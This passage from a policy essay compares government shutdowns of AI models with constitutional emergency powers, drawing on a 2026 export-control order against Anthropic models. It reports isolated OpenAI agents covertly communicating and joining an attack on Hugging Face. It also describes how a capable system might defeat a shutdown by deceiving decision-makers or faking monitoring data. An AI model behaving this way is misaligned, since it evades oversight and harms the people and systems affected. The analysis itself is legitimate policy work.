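A company may also prefer to settle. When the Commerce Department's order of 12 June took two Anthropic models offline, Anthropic disputed the evidence in public but negotiated with the government. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The order had by then lasted 18 days, and Legion's suit ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

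The suit might have failed anyway. In an earlier case, *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a federal appeals court held that Congress had in effect barred courts from reviewing the Commerce Department's functions under the export control statute. That ruling does not bind the courts in Washington, D.C., where Legion sued, and constitutional claims may survive it. But a right to sue offers little protection if the government can choose to act under a law that prevents judicial review.

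### Is a shutdown easier to reverse?

Shutting down a model is easier to reverse than imprisoning a person, who cannot get back the months spent in a cell. The American bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights so that it can switch the model back on. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its June order.

The pause still did damage. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That is a litigant's claim, and the case ended too quickly for anyone to test it. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argued that the order hurt people who use the models to defend computer networks and showed allied governments that Washington can cut off their access at will.

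Even so, a lost contract is less serious than a lost year of someone's life, and this favours letting a government act first and face review afterwards. It does not make review unnecessary, because a shutdown that is technically easy to reverse still continues until someone with the authority to lift it does so.

### Speed and secrecy

In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the law on interrupting dangerous systems, notes that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, so a legislature asked to approve a shutdown in the first hours would not have known which model to shut down.

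The need to act within minutes is a good reason not to require a vote before a shutdown begins. It has much less force at hour 73, when the model is already off. The German deemed declaration already separates starting an emergency from continuing it, by letting one start without a vote and allowing parliament to end it later. Its weakness for AI shutdowns is that it never requires parliament to decide whether the emergency should continue.

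The evidence for an AI emergency may be both secret and hard to understand. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, borrows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for AI systems that even their designers cannot fully explain, used by national security agencies that keep their reasons classified. Members of parliament can form a view about whether there are riots, but few could judge a claim that a model has concealed a dangerous ability.

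With the June order, for example, the public saw the Commerce Department's letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, but it covered foreign nationals from every country and did not specify the military intelligence uses at issue.

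The two sides also disagreed about the basic facts. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a way around the safeguards of one model, Fable 5, enabled "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Both sides had an interest in the answer, and no neutral body had to decide between them before the models went offline.

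Technical evidence could make review easier because tests can be repeated, provided that the reviewers have access to the model and do not work for the official who gave the order. If a government claims that a prompt makes a model dangerous, an expert panel with security clearance could try the same prompt on that model and its rivals within a day. No such test could have checked the conspiracy that Gandhi's ministers described in 1975. Tests would help less with an incident that depended on unusual conditions nobody could recreate.

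### What the two kinds of emergency share

**The government controls the information about the danger.** In July 1975 India's parliament had to rely on ministers' descriptions of the threat, and courts may have to do the same in an AI emergency. Rozenshtein warned in a 2025 lecture that American judges usually defer when a president invokes national security, and that the president's own AI systems might soon determine what counts as a threat. AI companies can publish a competing account, as Anthropic did in June, but they also have reason to play down a danger, so their denials do not replace an independent assessment.

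**Governments want control of powerful technology.** The June order covered one company. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, published by Just Security, reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. While the order was in force, the defence secretary publicly celebrated removing Anthropic from the Pentagon. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. That aim sounds broader than fixing one weakness in a model's safeguards.

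None of this proves a bad motive. Perez reports that OpenAI also delayed a release that month at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about advanced models in general. The government also had reason to end the ban, because a long one could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. Still, the constitutional record offers little reason to rely on ministers' restraint.

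**Emergency measures tend to last.** France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the 2015 terrorist attacks. It ran until 2017, according to *Permanent Emergency*, a comparative study of emergency regimes. Rozenshtein imagines an AI-enabled attack on American infrastructure that is over in 48 hours, while the surveillance introduced in response stays in place.

The law on stopping AI does little to prevent this. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified when it could restart.

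The June case can support either side here. The government lifted the order after 18 days, so prolongation is not inevitable. A popular model also has many paying customers who want it back, an advantage detainees usually lack. But DW reports that the restrictions ended only after Anthropic had agreed to conditions. When Lutnick partly relaxed them on 26 June, he reserved the right to change their scope again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). De Gaulle also gave up his exceptional powers but kept some of the measures he had taken under them. A government would probably be most tempted to prolong restrictions on a model with few users, or one whose maker was out of favour.

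### What if delay is the greater danger?

Some researchers think safeguards of this kind address the wrong risk. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. It favors restraining even systems that are not directly dangerous if they could help build dangerous successors. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says authorities may need the capacity for rapid emergency shutdown, and warns that governments may not take the problem seriously until an emergency happens.

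Colgan and colleagues, who state this view most sharply, list several ways a shutdown could fail. One is that people take too long to agree that a system is out of control. A capable system could deliberately cause this failure by persuading or deceiving the people who decide, or by feeding them false monitoring data. A law that requires more people to agree therefore gives such a system more people it could mislead.

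Perez's data also suggest that failure to stop AI is common. Two language models coded about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, of which Perez kept 1,213. The models classified about 80% of those as cases in which nobody had stopped the system. Perez compares such failures to an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man's clothing caught in an escalator and began to strangle him. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

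The 80% figure covers incidents of many kinds, and few can have been emergencies of the sort these laws are meant for. Where someone could have stopped the system, Perez found that economic, informational and societal harms mostly involved a lack of legal or institutional authority, which supports creating new powers. For physical harms and AI agents, what was missing was mostly the technical means to stop the system. In those cases, a law that let ministers decide faster would have achieved little without working equipment.

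The argument from delay is strong against a vote before hour 0. It can also apply to a restart. Let *p* be the chance that one more week of shutdown prevents a disaster, *L* the loss if the disaster happens, and *C* the cost of the week. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

If keeping a model off for a week costs $50 million and the disaster it might cause would cost $10 billion, a chance of disaster above 0.5% justifies the week. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a chance of one in 20,000 justifies another week, and may justify the week after that too. A government that fears a big enough catastrophe can therefore defend keeping a model off indefinitely on almost no evidence. Supporters of El Salvador's emergency argue similarly about the gangs returning.

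Such a government may be right under the inequality, but the result depends heavily on the estimate of *p*. The official who ordered the shutdown is badly placed to make that estimate alone, because admitting that the danger has gone may mean admitting that it was never as large as the order implied. An independent body could accept the same formula and still insist on seeing the tests behind the estimate.

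### What can a drafter copy?

The constitutional safeguard that transfers best to AI is a rule that a shutdown can continue only if someone outside the executive agrees. The rule depends on their independence, which matters as much for AI as for martial law, and it does not delay the initial shutdown.

The value of a legislative vote as a check will vary with politics. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so from January a vote in Congress would be a real check on President Trump, which it would not have been under the outgoing Republican majority. Legislators may also want more shutdowns than the president does. On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to act, although only the president can formally declare one (Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). In the historical cases, the risk was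 that a legislature would be too weak to resist the government, but with AI a legislature might press a cautious government to go further, and a court would then be the better check.

American state governments face the same choice. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* notes that scholars have studied governors' emergency powers much more than the role of state legislatures, although many legislatures have gained authority since the pandemic. California's recommendations leave open who would order a shutdown and who would review it, so the state could give its legislature a role in these decisions.

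Automatic expiry is harder to copy. People regain their ordinary rights when a constitutional emergency lapses, but when a shutdown order lapses, a machine that may still be dangerous comes back on, perhaps only because a legislature failed to meet. When a full shutdown expires, the law could automatically replace it with a narrower restriction. The American bill already requires the secretary to consider some narrower restrictions when writing the rules, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. Feldgoise and colleagues likewise advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would halt an incident.

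The June case suggests that a narrower measure will often exist. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. If the order had expired after a week and been replaced by a requirement to build such a filter, the government would have kept most of the protection it said it wanted. That would not work for a model whose fault nobody understood. In that case, the government should have to persuade a court to keep the model off.

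Some safeguards would be of little use for AI emergency powers. India's protection of Article 21, which covers life and personal liberty, would help engineers whom a government detained but would not directly protect a company's product. A two-thirds vote before the powers begin, as Germany normally requires, would be too slow for an incident that spreads within hours. The ban on dissolving parliament matters for AI only because it keeps a legislature in place to vote on renewing the powers.

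A stricter shutdown statute gives officials more reason to keep using export controls instead, as they did in June. A drafter would therefore need to limit that use of export controls as well.
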